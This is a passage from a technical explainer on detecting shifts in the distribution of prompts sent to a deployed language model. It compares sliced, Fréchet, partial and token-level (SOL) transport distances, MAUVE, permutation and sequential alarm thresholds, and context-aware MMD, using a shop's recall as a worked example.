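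The **sliced** Wasserstein distance uses the shortcut for one dimension. The analyst draws a random direction $\theta$ of length 1, projects both samples onto it, computes the distance on the line by sorting, and averages over many directions:

$$SW_p^p(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[W_p^p(\theta\cdot X,\ \theta\cdot Y)\big]$$

Apart from the projections, each direction requires little more than two sorts, which take time proportional to $n\log n$. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the method to computer graphics in 2011. Each direction produces its own matching, and how to combine these matchings into a meaningful plan in the original space is still an open question, so the ranked list of prompts is harder to obtain.

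*Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) gives a number of random directions that is enough for a chosen accuracy. For unit-length embeddings with 768 coordinates and $p=1$, about 385 directions keep the error below 0.01 with 95% probability. But sliced distances in 768 dimensions are small, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given shift. If legal questions lie 0.98 from ordinary ones, the recall produces a sliced distance of only about 0.003, which is smaller than that error bound. By the same formula, guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes about 38,000 directions, although that is a worst case. Using the same directions for every batch at least prevents the choice of directions from adding day-to-day noise.

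The **Gaussian** version replaces each sample with a normal distribution that has the same mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the spread in every direction. The Wasserstein-2 distance then has a closed form:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

This is the Fréchet distance, and in one dimension it reduces to the previous section's formula in means and standard deviations. Researchers use it to score image generators (as the Fréchet inception distance) and text generators (as the Fréchet BERT distance). It is fast to compute even for large samples because it depends only on each set's mean and covariance.

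The Fréchet distance is 0 whenever two distributions have the same mean and covariance, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose half of the reference values are −1 and half are +1, while one eighth of the current values are −2, three quarters are 0 and one eighth are +2. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0. The true $W_2$ is 1, because every value has to move by 1. The recall does change the mean and covariance, but the Fréchet distance still understates the shift. If ordinary and legal questions each formed a tight cluster, the Fréchet distance would be about $0.21D$, compared with the true $W_2$ of $0.32D$.

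The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. With 768 coordinates it has 295,296 distinct entries, and 1,000 prompts supply only 768,000 numbers from which to estimate them. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) note in *SOL* that the image version is biased in finite samples and typically needs large samples.

| Version | Work for $n$ prompts per sample, $d$ coordinates | What it gives up |
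|---|---|---|
| Exact | Roughly $n^3$ | Speed, and accuracy in high dimensions |
| Sinkhorn | $n^2$ per pass | Sharp matches; the result depends on $\varepsilon$ |
| Sliced | $n\log n + nd$ per direction | A single transport plan, and power against shifts in a few directions |
| Gaussian (Fréchet) | $nd^2 + d^3$ | Everything except means and covariances |

### Why the exact distance needs so much data

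Two samples from the same distribution never coincide, so the exact distance between them is above zero even without a shift. Peyré shows that in $d \ge 3$ dimensions this error in $W_1$ can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 256 times as much when $d = 8$.

This happens because the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover a region in $d$ dimensions grows like $r^{-d}$, as *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains. A sample of $n$ points can occupy at most $n$ of those balls, so the typical gap between a point and its nearest neighbor in the other sample is about $n^{-1/d}$, and mass has to cross that gap. Peyré also proves a matching lower bound, which shows that without further assumptions, no method of estimating a distribution from $n$ samples can converge faster than this rate in this distance.

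Suppose, as an extreme case, that embeddings pointed in completely random directions in 768 dimensions. Two embeddings would be about 1.41 apart, and the nearest of 1,000 others to any given embedding would still be about 1.33 away. The exact $W_1$ between two samples of 1,000 would then be at least about 1.3, although the true distance is zero because both samples come from the same distribution.

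Real embeddings are less scattered. Peyré explains that their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary, can replace $d$ in the rate. If a shop's prompts varied in only eight ways, the error would shrink like $n^{-1/8}$ even with 768 coordinates. That is still slow, since halving the error of a 1,000-prompt sample would require 256,000 prompts.

The distance is easier to estimate when prompts repeat exactly. For a distribution on separate points, such as questions that customers select from a menu, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* gives a general rate of $n^{-1/(2p)}$ in any dimension. For $W_1$, halving the error then takes four times the data. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate can also change as the sample grows. If prompts form tight clusters, the error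 falls quickly at first because the clusters look like a few separate points. It falls slowly once the remaining error comes from differences within clusters. An operator who measures the error at 100 and 200 prompts therefore can't safely extrapolate to 10,000.

Part of this error is harmless for monitoring. If normal batches always lie about 0.70 from the reference sample, the operator can treat 0.70 as the baseline and set the alarm threshold to detect increases above it. The distance can also be easier to estimate when the two distributions differ. Peyré notes that the estimate's fluctuations can shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) warns that the usual argument, which adds the errors of the two samples, can overstate the total error.

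But the baseline also makes a real shift look smaller. Suppose matched ordinary prompts are 0.70 apart on average and legal questions are 0.98 from ordinary ones. After the recall, 90% of the matched pairs are still 0.70 apart on average and 10% are 0.98 apart, so the distance rises only from 0.70 to about 0.73. With unlimited data, it would have risen from 0 to about 0.10.

### What regularization and slicing recover

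For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the error of the Sinkhorn divergence shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, as does the error of MMD, so halving the error takes four times the data. In a simulation with normal distributions in three and six dimensions, Peyré found that the Sinkhorn divergence and MMD both came close to this rate, while the exact distance converged more slowly. However, the constant multiplying the Sinkhorn rate grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. In eight dimensions, the main term of Peyré's bound for small $\varepsilon$ grows about 4,000-fold each time $\varepsilon$ is halved. An $\varepsilon$ small enough to approximate exact transport may therefore bring back much of the sampling problem.

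The analyst can also smooth the data by replacing each embedding with a small bell-shaped cloud before computing the exact distance. If the true distributions are smooth enough, the error in eight dimensions then shrinks as $n^{-1/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 32 times the data instead of 256. But a direct implementation approximates each cloud with many points, and Peyré's safe choice for 1,000 prompts is about 250,000 points in total.

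Slicing compares the two sets along one-dimensional projections, so its convergence rate does not depend on the dimension $d$. For $p=1$ and bounded data, the error again shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. However, slicing loses power against a shift confined to a few directions, because the squared length of a vector $v$ along a random direction averages only $\lVert v\rVert^2/d$. Multiplying the result by $d$ restores the scale but magnifies the noise by the same factor.

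Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of one coordinate rises by 0.3. With 1,000 prompts per sample, a KS test on that coordinate has an expected gap of about 0.12, which usually exceeds the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 0.10. Along a typical random direction, the means differ by only about 0.01. Averaging over more directions does not solve this, because the average combines chance differences from all 768 coordinates. With no shift, the squared differences in sample means would sum to about 1.54 over the coordinates and vary by about 0.08 between pairs of samples, while the shift adds only 0.09.

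The same averaging helps when a shift is slight but widespread. If every coordinate's mean rises by 0.05, the sum increases by 1.92, far more than its usual variation. The gap on each coordinate is only about 0.02, so no single KS test is likely to detect it. An operator who is worried about a particular shift can add a direction for it, such as the line from the average shopping question to the average legal question. Nguyen also reviews methods that weight some directions more heavily than others.

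### SOL, which keeps every token

All these distances need one vector per prompt, whereas SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) keeps the hidden state of every token, so each text is a cloud of points and each sample is a collection of clouds. Kornhardt and colleagues designed SOL to score text generators, especially diffusion models. These models produce a whole text by gradually removing noise and give no exact probability for it. They tested SOL on generated text, web pages and news articles, but not on prompts sent to a deployed model.

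Exact transport between two collections of clouds is a nested problem. The cost of matching two texts is itself a Wasserstein distance between their clouds, so with 5,000 texts on each side there are 25 million small transport problems to solve before the large one. SOL uses slices at both levels:

1. Draw a random direction and project every token's hidden state onto it, which turns each text into a list of numbers.
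2. Sort each list to get the text's quantile function $Q(s)$, the value below which a share $s$ of its tokens fall. Texts of 20 and 500 tokens both become functions on the interval from 0 to 1, so their lengths need not match.
3. Draw a random smooth function $g$ on that interval and compute $\int_0^1 Q(s)g(s)\,ds$, which turns each text into a single number.
4. Sort the numbers from each sample, match them in order and average the squared differences.
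5. Repeat this for every combination of, by default, 1,024 directions and 1,024 functions. Average the results, multiply by the dimension of the hidden states, and take the square root.

The functions $g$ retain information that averaging the tokens would lose. In the earlier example, one text has tokens at −1 and +1 and another has them at −3 and +3. If $g$ is 1 everywhere, step 3 gives 0 for both texts, as mean pooling does. If $g$ is −1 on the first half of the interval and +1 on the second, step 3 gives 1 for the first text and 3 for the second. This $g$ jumps in the middle, but smooth functions that rise from negative to positive also separate the texts.

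The exact SOL distance between two samples is zero only if they contain the same texts in the same proportions, provided that the language model never gives two different texts the same final hidden state. In practice, SOL is an estimate from finitely many texts and slices. Before the scaling in step 5, Kornhardt and colleagues bound its average error by

$$\frac{\sqrt{8}\,R\sqrt{m_2}}{n^{1/4}} + 2R\left(\frac{m_2^2}{L_\xi}+\frac{m_4}{L_g}\right)^{1/4}$$

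Here $n$ is the number of texts per sample, $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains all the hidden states, $L_\xi$ is the number of directions, $L_g$ is the number of functions, and $m_2$ and $m_4$ are the average second and fourth powers of the size of $g$. The exponents do not depend on the dimension, but halving the first term takes 16 times as many texts.

The slow rate comes from using $W_2$. Suppose the numbers in step 4 are $-B$ or $+B$ with equal probability. In a sample of $n$ texts, the share at $+B$ will be off by roughly $1/\sqrt n$, and that much mass must move a distance of $2B$. The error in $W_2^2$ is then proportional to $B^2/\sqrt n$, so the error in $W_2$ is proportional to $B/n^{1/4}$. With $W_1$, the error in this example would shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

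The bound is a loose guarantee. For 5,000 texts, its first term is about $0.34R$, while the hidden states can be at most $2R$ apart. The estimate was much steadier in an experiment with GPT-2 Large as the encoder. It was already stable at about 1,024 directions and functions, and for samples of up to about 5,000 texts, the choice of texts caused more variation than the choice of slices. Two separate samples of 5,000 real web texts scored 0.20, while text from a standard left-to-right language model scored 1.06 against real text. As with the other distances, SOL is above zero even without a shift, so an operator would need to measure its normal level.

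### Collapsed and corrupted text

Mode collapse occurs when a generator keeps producing the same few texts. To imitate it, Kornhardt and colleagues took two separate sets of 3,000 web texts and gradually replaced one set with copies of a single text. SOL rose sharply, but the two measures that researchers commonly use for such generators did not reveal the collapse. The variety of tokens within each text hardly changed, and generative perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict the texts, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Both measures average scores for individual texts, so, like detectors that examine prompts one at a time, they can miss changes that appear only when texts are compared with each other.

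Another experiment is closer to the recall because it changed the mix of topics. The reference sample was half world news and half sports news. Kornhardt and colleagues then gradually removed the sports articles or added business and technology articles, with 5,000 articles in each sample. SOL rose at every step in both directions, including the smallest steps of 1%. These results are averages over five sets of articles, so they don't show how often a single batch would set off an alarm. A simpler method, the sliced Wasserstein distance on averaged token vectors, had rank correlations of 1.000 and 0.9995, against SOL's 1.000 in both cases. Because it did almost as well, this experiment gives little reason to keep every token when looking for changes of topic.

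The extra detail matters more for changes in wording and order. The same study made ten kinds of edits to web texts and divided each distance by its value for unedited text. Shuffling selected words raised the SOL distance to about 16 times its unedited value and the simpler method's distance to about 11 times. Rearranging sentences raised them to 2.6 and 2.1 times. The SOL ratio was higher for every kind of edit except duplicating some passages and deleting others.

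The choice of encoder affected the results too. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 Large but by only 2% to 6% with three sentence encoders. They consider this a weakness of the sentence encoders because they want to detect any difference between generated and real text. A shop operator might prefer the sentence encoders, because slightly garbling a question about a coat doesn't change its topic.

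Encoders that process text from left to right also give too much weight to the start of a text, because an early change affects every later hidden state. Shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340 with GPT-2 Large, while the same edit in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. The two edits had similar effects with Dream, a model in which every token's hidden state can depend on the whole text, so the study recommends Dream.

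### SOL compared with MAUVE

MAUVE, the score that Seegmiller and Preum used to compare prompts, instead represents each text by one vector, sorts both samples together into $K$ clusters, and compares the share of each sample that falls in each cluster. The score approaches 0 as the samples fall into separate clusters.

Kornhardt and colleagues criticize MAUVE for depending on the sample size and the number of clusters. With the usual choice of one cluster for every ten texts, the score for a given generator kept falling as the sample grew and had not settled by 5,000 texts. MAUVE scores are therefore comparable only when the sample sizes and numbers of clusters match.

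MAUVE can also fall close to its minimum before the shift is at its largest. With averaged token vectors, inserting a fixed marker string at random places lowered MAUVE from 0.97 to 0.47 at one marker for every 20 words, 0.06 at one for every 10 words, and 0.01 at one for every word. It therefore barely distinguished moderate from total corruption. SOL kept rising over the whole range of insertion rates with all four of the language models used as encoders. Seegmiller and Preum also averaged hidden states, and their MAUVE scores of about 0.05 for prompts from different places may be close to the minimum. If so, those scores show that the prompts differ but not by how much.

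MAUVE's standard version uses the last token's hidden state instead, which makes it depend heavily on how texts end. In one comparison of two generators, cutting the last eight tokens from every text shrank the difference between their scores from 0.168 to 0.024. This dependence comes from the embedding, not the clustering. When Kornhardt and colleagues computed a sliced Wasserstein distance on last-token states, replacing ten tokens at the end of each text raised the distance from 0.97 to 23.9, while replacing ten at the beginning raised it only to 2.6. Switching from MAUVE to a transport distance would therefore not help if the operator kept the same embedding.

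SOL also agreed somewhat better with human judgments of generated text. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, its lowest rank correlation with ratings of how human the text seemed was 0.88 with GPT-2 Large as the encoder, compared with 0.86 for MAUVE. With Dream as the encoder, the figures were 0.95 for SOL and 0.88 for MAUVE. Eight combinations are few for such a comparison, and a prompt monitor does not need to measure how human text seems.

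Computing the distance takes much less time than computing the hidden states. For 5,000 texts per sample on one high-end consumer graphics card, the distance took about 1 second with 1,024 directions and functions, and 19 seconds with the 8,192 of each that the study recommends for Dream. The hidden states took 71 seconds for GPT-2 Large and 376 for Dream. A monitor that collects hidden states from the deployed model avoids most of that computation, but if the model processes text from left to right, the monitor also has the bias towards the start of each prompt.

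## Setting the alarm and allowing for narrow batches

Two samples from the same distribution always lie some distance apart, and the normal distance depends on the sample size, so the cutoff for an alarm should too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, used census records to test a common rule that raises an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. The PSI compares the shares of two samples that fall in each of several bins. Over 30 simulated days without any shift, the rule raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 records, but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. With ten equally full bins and 50 records, chance alone gives a single column of data an average PSI of about 0.18.

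### The permutation null

A monitor therefore needs a null distribution, meaning the distances that would occur if nothing had changed. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, a paper on comparing political preferences, gets it from a permutation test. Let $W_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed distance, and let $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(B)}$ be the distances between mock samples, which the analyst makes by shuffling the pooled prompts and splitting them into groups of the original sizes, $n$ and $m$. The p-value is

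$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : W^{(b)} \ge W_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the observed split. *Exact testing with random permutations* shows when the formula is exact, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave the 1 out and can return a p-value of zero. With 99 shuffles, the observed distance is larger than all 99 shuffled distances in about 1% of normal batches. If the package returns zero for those batches, the monitor will raise a false alarm on each of them, even with a threshold of 0.001.

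The test is valid for any distance as long as the prompts are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) proves this for the sliced distance with any sample size and any number of random directions. Using too few directions therefore cannot raise the false positive rate above the chosen level, though it can make the test miss a shift.

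Runs of related prompts break that assumption. The remedy is to keep each customer's prompts together when shuffling, instead of shuffling single prompts. Hung recommends the same for surveys in which each respondent answers several questions.

In Hung's simulations, a test at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis in 4.4% to 5.1% of cases without a shift. Its power depended on how widespread the shift was. One simulation compared groups of 1,000 profiles, each with six attributes that took one of three values. Without a shift, each value had a share of one third. The test always detected a change to shares of about 27%, 33% and 40% on all six attributes, but it detected the same change on a single attribute 35% of the time.

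Political scientists often use the bootstrap instead. It resamples each group with replacement and puts an interval around the observed distance. Hung shows that the resampled distances inherit the upward bias of the observed distance. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of a shift.

The mock distances also give a rough estimate of the shift's size. Hung subtracts their average from the observed distance and sets negative results to zero. For the recall at the shop, where the distance rose from a baseline of 0.70 to 0.73, the excess is 0.03. Hung warns that the excess is not an unbiased estimate of the distance between the populations, and in this example the true distance was about 0.10. A few isolated prompts can also account for most of the excess, so a large value may come from one customer who pasted in a page of code.

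### A null built from reference data alone

With exact transport, 999 shuffles take about 17 minutes if each takes one second. A monitor that tests 100 batches a day would need almost 28 hours of computation for each day of traffic.

Viehmann reduces the computation by changing the null hypothesis slightly. The hypothesis becomes that the current data come from the reference distribution, rather than that both samples come from one unspecified distribution. The operator can therefore learn which distances are normal from reference data alone. Before deployment, the operator collects $n+m$ reference prompts, splits them at random into groups of $n$ and $m$ many times, and stores the distance between the groups each time. Each new batch then requires only one distance calculation and a comparison with the stored values.

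The two nulls agree when nothing has changed, but they can differ after a shift. If the current prompts are much more varied than the reference prompts, the pooled version spreads them across both mock samples, which can raise the mock distances and make the observed distance look less unusual. The reference-only version avoids this, and Viehmann found that it made detection more reliable.

The simulated batches must not share prompts with the reference sample. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) points out that shared items make the simulated distances too small, which sets the threshold too low. In optimal transport, for example, a prompt that appears in both samples can be matched to itself at zero distance.

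With a thousand stored distances, the smallest p-value that can be estimated directly is about 0.001. Viehmann estimates smaller p-values by fitting a shifted gamma distribution to the stored distances and using its tail. The fit looked reasonable on image data, but p-values for distances far beyond the largest stored one depend on the choice of distribution.

### WiRED, a ratio in place of a p-value

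WiRED (Wasserstein Ratio of Embedded Representations) compares the distance between two sets with the distance inside one of them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it for images. They were checking tests that claim to tell whether a model had trained on a given picture, and suspected that these tests were merely detecting differences between two collections of pictures. From set $S_1$ they draw two subsets with no images in common, $S_{11}$ and $S_{12}$, and from set $S_2$ a subset $S_2'$ of matching size. The score is

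$$\text{WiRED} = \frac{SW(S_{11}, S_2')}{SW(S_{11}, S_{12})}$$

where $SW$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance. A value near 1 means that the sets differ about as much as two halves of the same set. Matching the sizes matters, because smaller samples lie further apart by chance. Hung criticizes a similar method that splits the baseline sample in half but then compares the whole of it with a group of another size.

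Zhu and colleagues compute the ratio under two representations and keep the larger value as the score. One representation uses the features of an image classifier, and the other measures fine texture. The score was between 2.10 and 6.60 on four pairs of sets with known shifts, and between 0.94 and 1.25 on seven pairs made by randomly splitting one source. In a test on real photographs and AI-generated images with the same captions, a simple linear classifier on the texture measurements separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.87 for a neural network trained on the images. For prompts, an operator could pair a sentence encoder with measurements of length and punctuation.

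WiRED is quick to compute and easy to explain, but it has no built-in threshold. The ratio depends on sample size. Under a real shift, the numerator approaches a positive value as the samples grow, while the denominator shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many prompts can double the ratio for the same shift. Taking the larger of two ratios also raises the score when nothing has changed. To set an alarm threshold, an operator can compute WiRED on many batches of held-out reference prompts and choose the threshold from those values.

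### A hundred tests a day

A test at the 1% level that runs on 100 separate windows of prompts a day will raise about one false alarm a day. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 63%. Viehmann notes that a 1% threshold would not work well for a tool that tests several hundred times a day.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To get about one false alarm in 30 days, the operator needs a threshold of 1 in 3,000, which requires at least 2,999 shuffles or stored distances. A stricter threshold makes real shifts harder to detect. For operators running many monitors at once, for different customer groups or measures, Dolin and colleagues suggest procedures that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

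Overlapping windows complicate the calculation. If a window holds the latest 1,000 prompts and moves forward by 10 at a time, consecutive windows share 990 prompts. Their distances are therefore nearly equal, and an unusual run of prompts stays in the window for about 100 tests. False alarms then come in clusters separated by long gaps. On average, the first one arrives later than the threshold implies, which means the monitor is stricter than the operator intended and slower to detect real shifts.

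Cobb and colleagues set thresholds that account for the overlap. They randomly split the reference data into a fixed sample and a short artificial stream, slide the window along the stream one item at a time, and record the distances. After repeating this thousands of times, they set the first threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the streams exceed it. They discard those streams, set the second threshold the same way from the rest, and continue until every item in the window has been replaced, after which the threshold stays fixed. The chance of a false alarm is thus $\alpha$ at every step, and the average wait for one is $1/\alpha$ steps.

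On artificial data with windows of 25 points, the average wait for a false alarm was within about 1% of its target, while two earlier methods typically missed theirs by 15% to 25%. On medical scans, Cobb and colleagues aimed for one false alarm in 5,000 scans and observed one in 4,949. When scans from a new hospital began to arrive, the detector needed 53 of them on average to raise an alarm. The detector used MMD, but the method accepts any distance. With exact transport, 25,000 simulated streams with windows of 1,000 prompts would require computing up to 25 million distances, or more than nine months of computation at one second each, so the sliced distance is a more realistic choice.

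### Tests that run continuously

Sequential tests avoid the problem of repeated looks by accumulating evidence from one prompt to the next. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared such a test with a rolling z-test, which it calls the industry default, on systems that use a language model to judge the quality of outputs. On drift-free streams from two datasets, the z-test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of cases, while the sequential test did so in 3%.

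The running product in *SCOPE* is a test of this kind. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but this guarantee holds only until the next alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that an operator who resets the test after each alarm has to divide the permitted error among the restarts.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control the average wait for a false alarm instead. Their monitor behaves like a gambler who bets that the stream has changed. Before each text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to choose a function $f_t$ that should be high for texts after the change and low for texts before it. The return on the bet is

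$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i)$$

where $X_t$ is the new text and $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are calibration texts from before any change. The monitor then updates its wealth, starting from $M_0 = 0$:

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet and is small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

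The added 1 is a new stake at every step, in case the change has only just begun. If nothing has changed and the calibration set is large, the bets make no net gain on average, so the expected wealth grows only by these stakes, one per text. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least $1/\alpha$ texts. The proof requires the calibration set to grow without limit, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments. For a shop with 100,000 prompts a day, $\alpha$ would have to be one in a million to guarantee an average of ten days between false alarms.

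Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, where the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Monitors that kept relearning $f_t$ detected the change sooner than monitors with a fixed score. The fastest one used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, and it soon converged on whether the review mentioned ambiance. In a second test, on notes that an AI tool had drafted for doctors, an update had changed the whole structure of the text, and a classifier on embeddings detected the change sooner than the yes-or-no questions did. Both tests used text rather than images, so they are closer to prompts than most of the evidence on alarms. The study did not include a transport distance, but the result for fixed scores suggests that a monitor that learns what to look for could also detect shifts sooner than one with a fixed distance.

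### When normal batches are narrow

All these thresholds assume that a normal batch looks like a random draw from the reference distribution. Viehmann objects that this is often unrealistic. Users' interests cluster in time, so an hour of search queries will not cover everything in a reference sample that took months to collect. Viehmann saw tests give p-values as low as $10^{-10}$ when people who inspected the data found no relevant change.

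Suppose ten topics each make up a tenth of the shop's reference prompts, and any two topics lie a distance $D$ apart. One evening a courier strike begins, and every customer asks about delivery. Nine tenths of the mass has to move, so $W_1$ is about $0.9D$, nine times the figure for the recall. The model may still answer all these questions well.

Collecting prompts over a longer period would smooth out such evenings but delay every alarm. The operator could also raise the threshold until normal evenings stop setting off the alarm, but a threshold above $0.9D$ would miss the recall at $0.1D$. Checking prompts one at a time would accept the delivery questions, but it would also accept a collapse of the input, such as Viehmann's example of a camera frozen on an ordinary picture.

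### Partial transport

Viehmann solves this by comparing the batch with only the part of the reference sample that fits it best. Let $\alpha$ now be the share of the reference to match. Each of the $N$ reference prompts $x_i$ has mass $1/N$, as before, but each of the $M$ current prompts $y_j$ has mass $\alpha/M$. A dummy point at a large distance $L$ from every reference prompt supplies the remaining $1-\alpha$ of the current mass. Viehmann sets $L$ to 1.1 times the largest distance between a reference and a current point.

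An ordinary transport solver can handle this problem. Whatever plan it chooses, exactly $1-\alpha$ of the reference mass goes to the dummy, at a total cost of $(1-\alpha)L^p$. Since that cost is fixed, the solver can save only on the rest, so it sends the least suitable reference prompts to the dummy and matches the others as cheaply as possible. The partial distance leaves out the dummy's cost and rescales what remains:

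$$\big(W_p^{\alpha}\big)^p = \frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d(x_i,y_j)^p\,P_{ij}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the dummy has no mass, and the partial distance is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. If there is a single current prompt $y$ and $\alpha = 1/N$, the prompt has the same mass as one reference prompt, so the optimal plan takes all of it from the nearest one. The sum is then $\tfrac1N \min_i d(x_i,y)^p$. Dividing by $\alpha$ and taking the $p$th root gives $\min_i d(x_i,y)$, the distance to the nearest neighbor, which is a common score for single unusual inputs.

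Between these extremes, setting $\alpha = M/N$ requires each current prompt to match a different reference prompt. The method can then detect the frozen camera, because 50 copies of one picture have to match 50 different reference pictures, and most of those will be some distance away even if the nearest is almost identical.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how much concentration counts as normal. Any group of prompts can grow to $1/\alpha$ times its reference share without adding to the distance, apart from the usual distances between similar prompts. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the courier strike no longer registers, because delivery questions grew exactly tenfold. Nor does the recall, because legal questions grew only sixfold, from 2% to 12%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the recall produces a distance of $0.08D$ and the strike one of $0.8D$. There is no value of $\alpha$ at which the alarm ignores the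 strike but flags the recall. Partial transport suits an operator who worries about unfamiliar prompts and does not mind surges in familiar ones.

### Viehmann's experiment

Viehmann tested the idea on STL10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A neural network reduced each image to 32 features. The reference sample had 1,000 images and each batch had 50. Half of the batches were random draws from all classes, and half came from a single class, to imitate narrow but normal traffic. Viehmann simulated drift by blurring images at three strengths, the middle of which lowered the network's accuracy from 93.6% to 85.6%. A good detector had to flag blurred batches and accept sharp ones, whether they came from one class or all ten.

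The full versions of MMD and the Wasserstein distance raised many false alarms on batches of sharp images from a single class. Partial Wasserstein raised far fewer on those batches but missed many blurred ones. Both Wasserstein detectors did badly until the blur was strong, while the MMD detectors performed well over a much wider range of blur strengths. Partial MMD, which combined this sensitivity with tolerance for narrow batches, did best.

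Partial MMD gives the reference points unequal weights, chosen to minimize the MMD. No weight may exceed $1/(\alpha N)$, the same limit on growth as in partial transport. Finding the best weights directly took about 2.5 seconds per batch. Viehmann's shortcut, which took less than 0.14 seconds, solves the partial transport problem first and gives each reference point a weight proportional to the mass it sends to the current sample. The resulting value approximated the true partial MMD poorly but worked well as a detector. In this experiment, transport was more useful for weighting the reference points than for measuring how they differed from the current sample.

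Sample size may explain part of the Wasserstein detectors' weakness. Partial Wasserstein got worse with batches of 20 and better with batches of 100, while the MMD detectors changed little. Partial Wasserstein's results also varied more between runs, possibly because they depended on how well the network had learned its features. Viehmann did not test text, and the ranking could differ for prompts because a change of topic moves some of them a long way, whereas blur changes every image a little.

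### Stating which changes are acceptable

Another approach is to specify what may change. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, attach a context to each input, such as the time of day or the probability that it belongs to each known topic. Their test checks whether current inputs still resemble reference inputs with similar contexts. It uses a weighted form of MMD that gives little weight to pairs with dissimilar contexts. Ordinary shuffling would break the link between an input's context and the sample it belongs to, so they fit a classifier to estimate the probability that an input with a given context is current, and use those probabilities to assign the mock labels.

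In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary two-sample tests badly miscalibrated, while the new test kept the right false positive rate. On photographs in six broad classes, with the image model's own predictions as the context, the new test also detected changes within one or two classes better than standard MMD did. When three or more classes changed, the two tests were about equal.

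For the shop, the result depends on which context the test uses. If the context is the topic, the test accepts both the courier strike and the recall, but it can detect a new kind of delivery question. If the context is the hour of the day, the test accepts the usual evening rush but can flag the recall, because legal questions are now more common than they used to be at that hour. It would also flag the strike. Partial transport does not require choosing a context, but it treats all surges of the same size alike. The context-aware test also needs reference prompts for every context in the current batch, so it cannot be used for the shop's first holiday season.

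### Tracing an alarm to particular prompts

After an alarm, the operator can rank the current prompts by how far the transport plan moves them and look at the reference prompts the plan pairs them with. Viehmann suggests checking whether the two members of a pair belong to the same class and how the distance between them compares with the average. After the recall, the longest moves would pair legal questions with ordinary shopping questions, and someone reading a few of these pairs can see that the subject has changed.

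MMD has a counterpart called the witness function, which gives every point $z$ a score:

$$f(z) = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M k(y_j,z) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N k(x_i,z)$$

The score is high where current prompts are denser than reference prompts, and negative where they are sparser. If the kernel is near 1 within a topic and near 0 between topics, each legal question scores about 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, and each ordinary question scores about −0.10. All 120 legal questions rank equally, whereas the transport plan puts only about 100 of them at the top. The witness function can also score prompts that are in neither sample, but it does not supply a matching reference prompt for comparison.

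When the kernel between two groups of prompts is near 0, the witness function, like a classifier's accuracy, does not reflect how far apart the groups are. The transport plan does, and a partial plan also narrows the search for unfamiliar prompts, because it matches familiar prompts to nearby ones and leaves mainly the unfamiliar ones with long moves.

Even a normal batch has some prompt at the top of the list. To judge whether the top pairs are unusual, the operator can compare their distances with the longest moves in the simulated batches used to set the threshold. A monitor that uses the sliced distance or MMD for its daily alarms can still produce this kind of explanation, since solving one exact transport problem after an alarm takes little time.

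## Fisher-Rao distances on embeddings

A transport distance depends on how far the embeddings have moved, even if they often vary by that much anyway. Information geometry measures the move against the normal variation. Its basic quantity is the Fisher information matrix. For a family of distributions $p(x;\theta)$ with parameters $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, the entries of this matrix are

$$g_{ij}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(X;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(X;\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\right]$$

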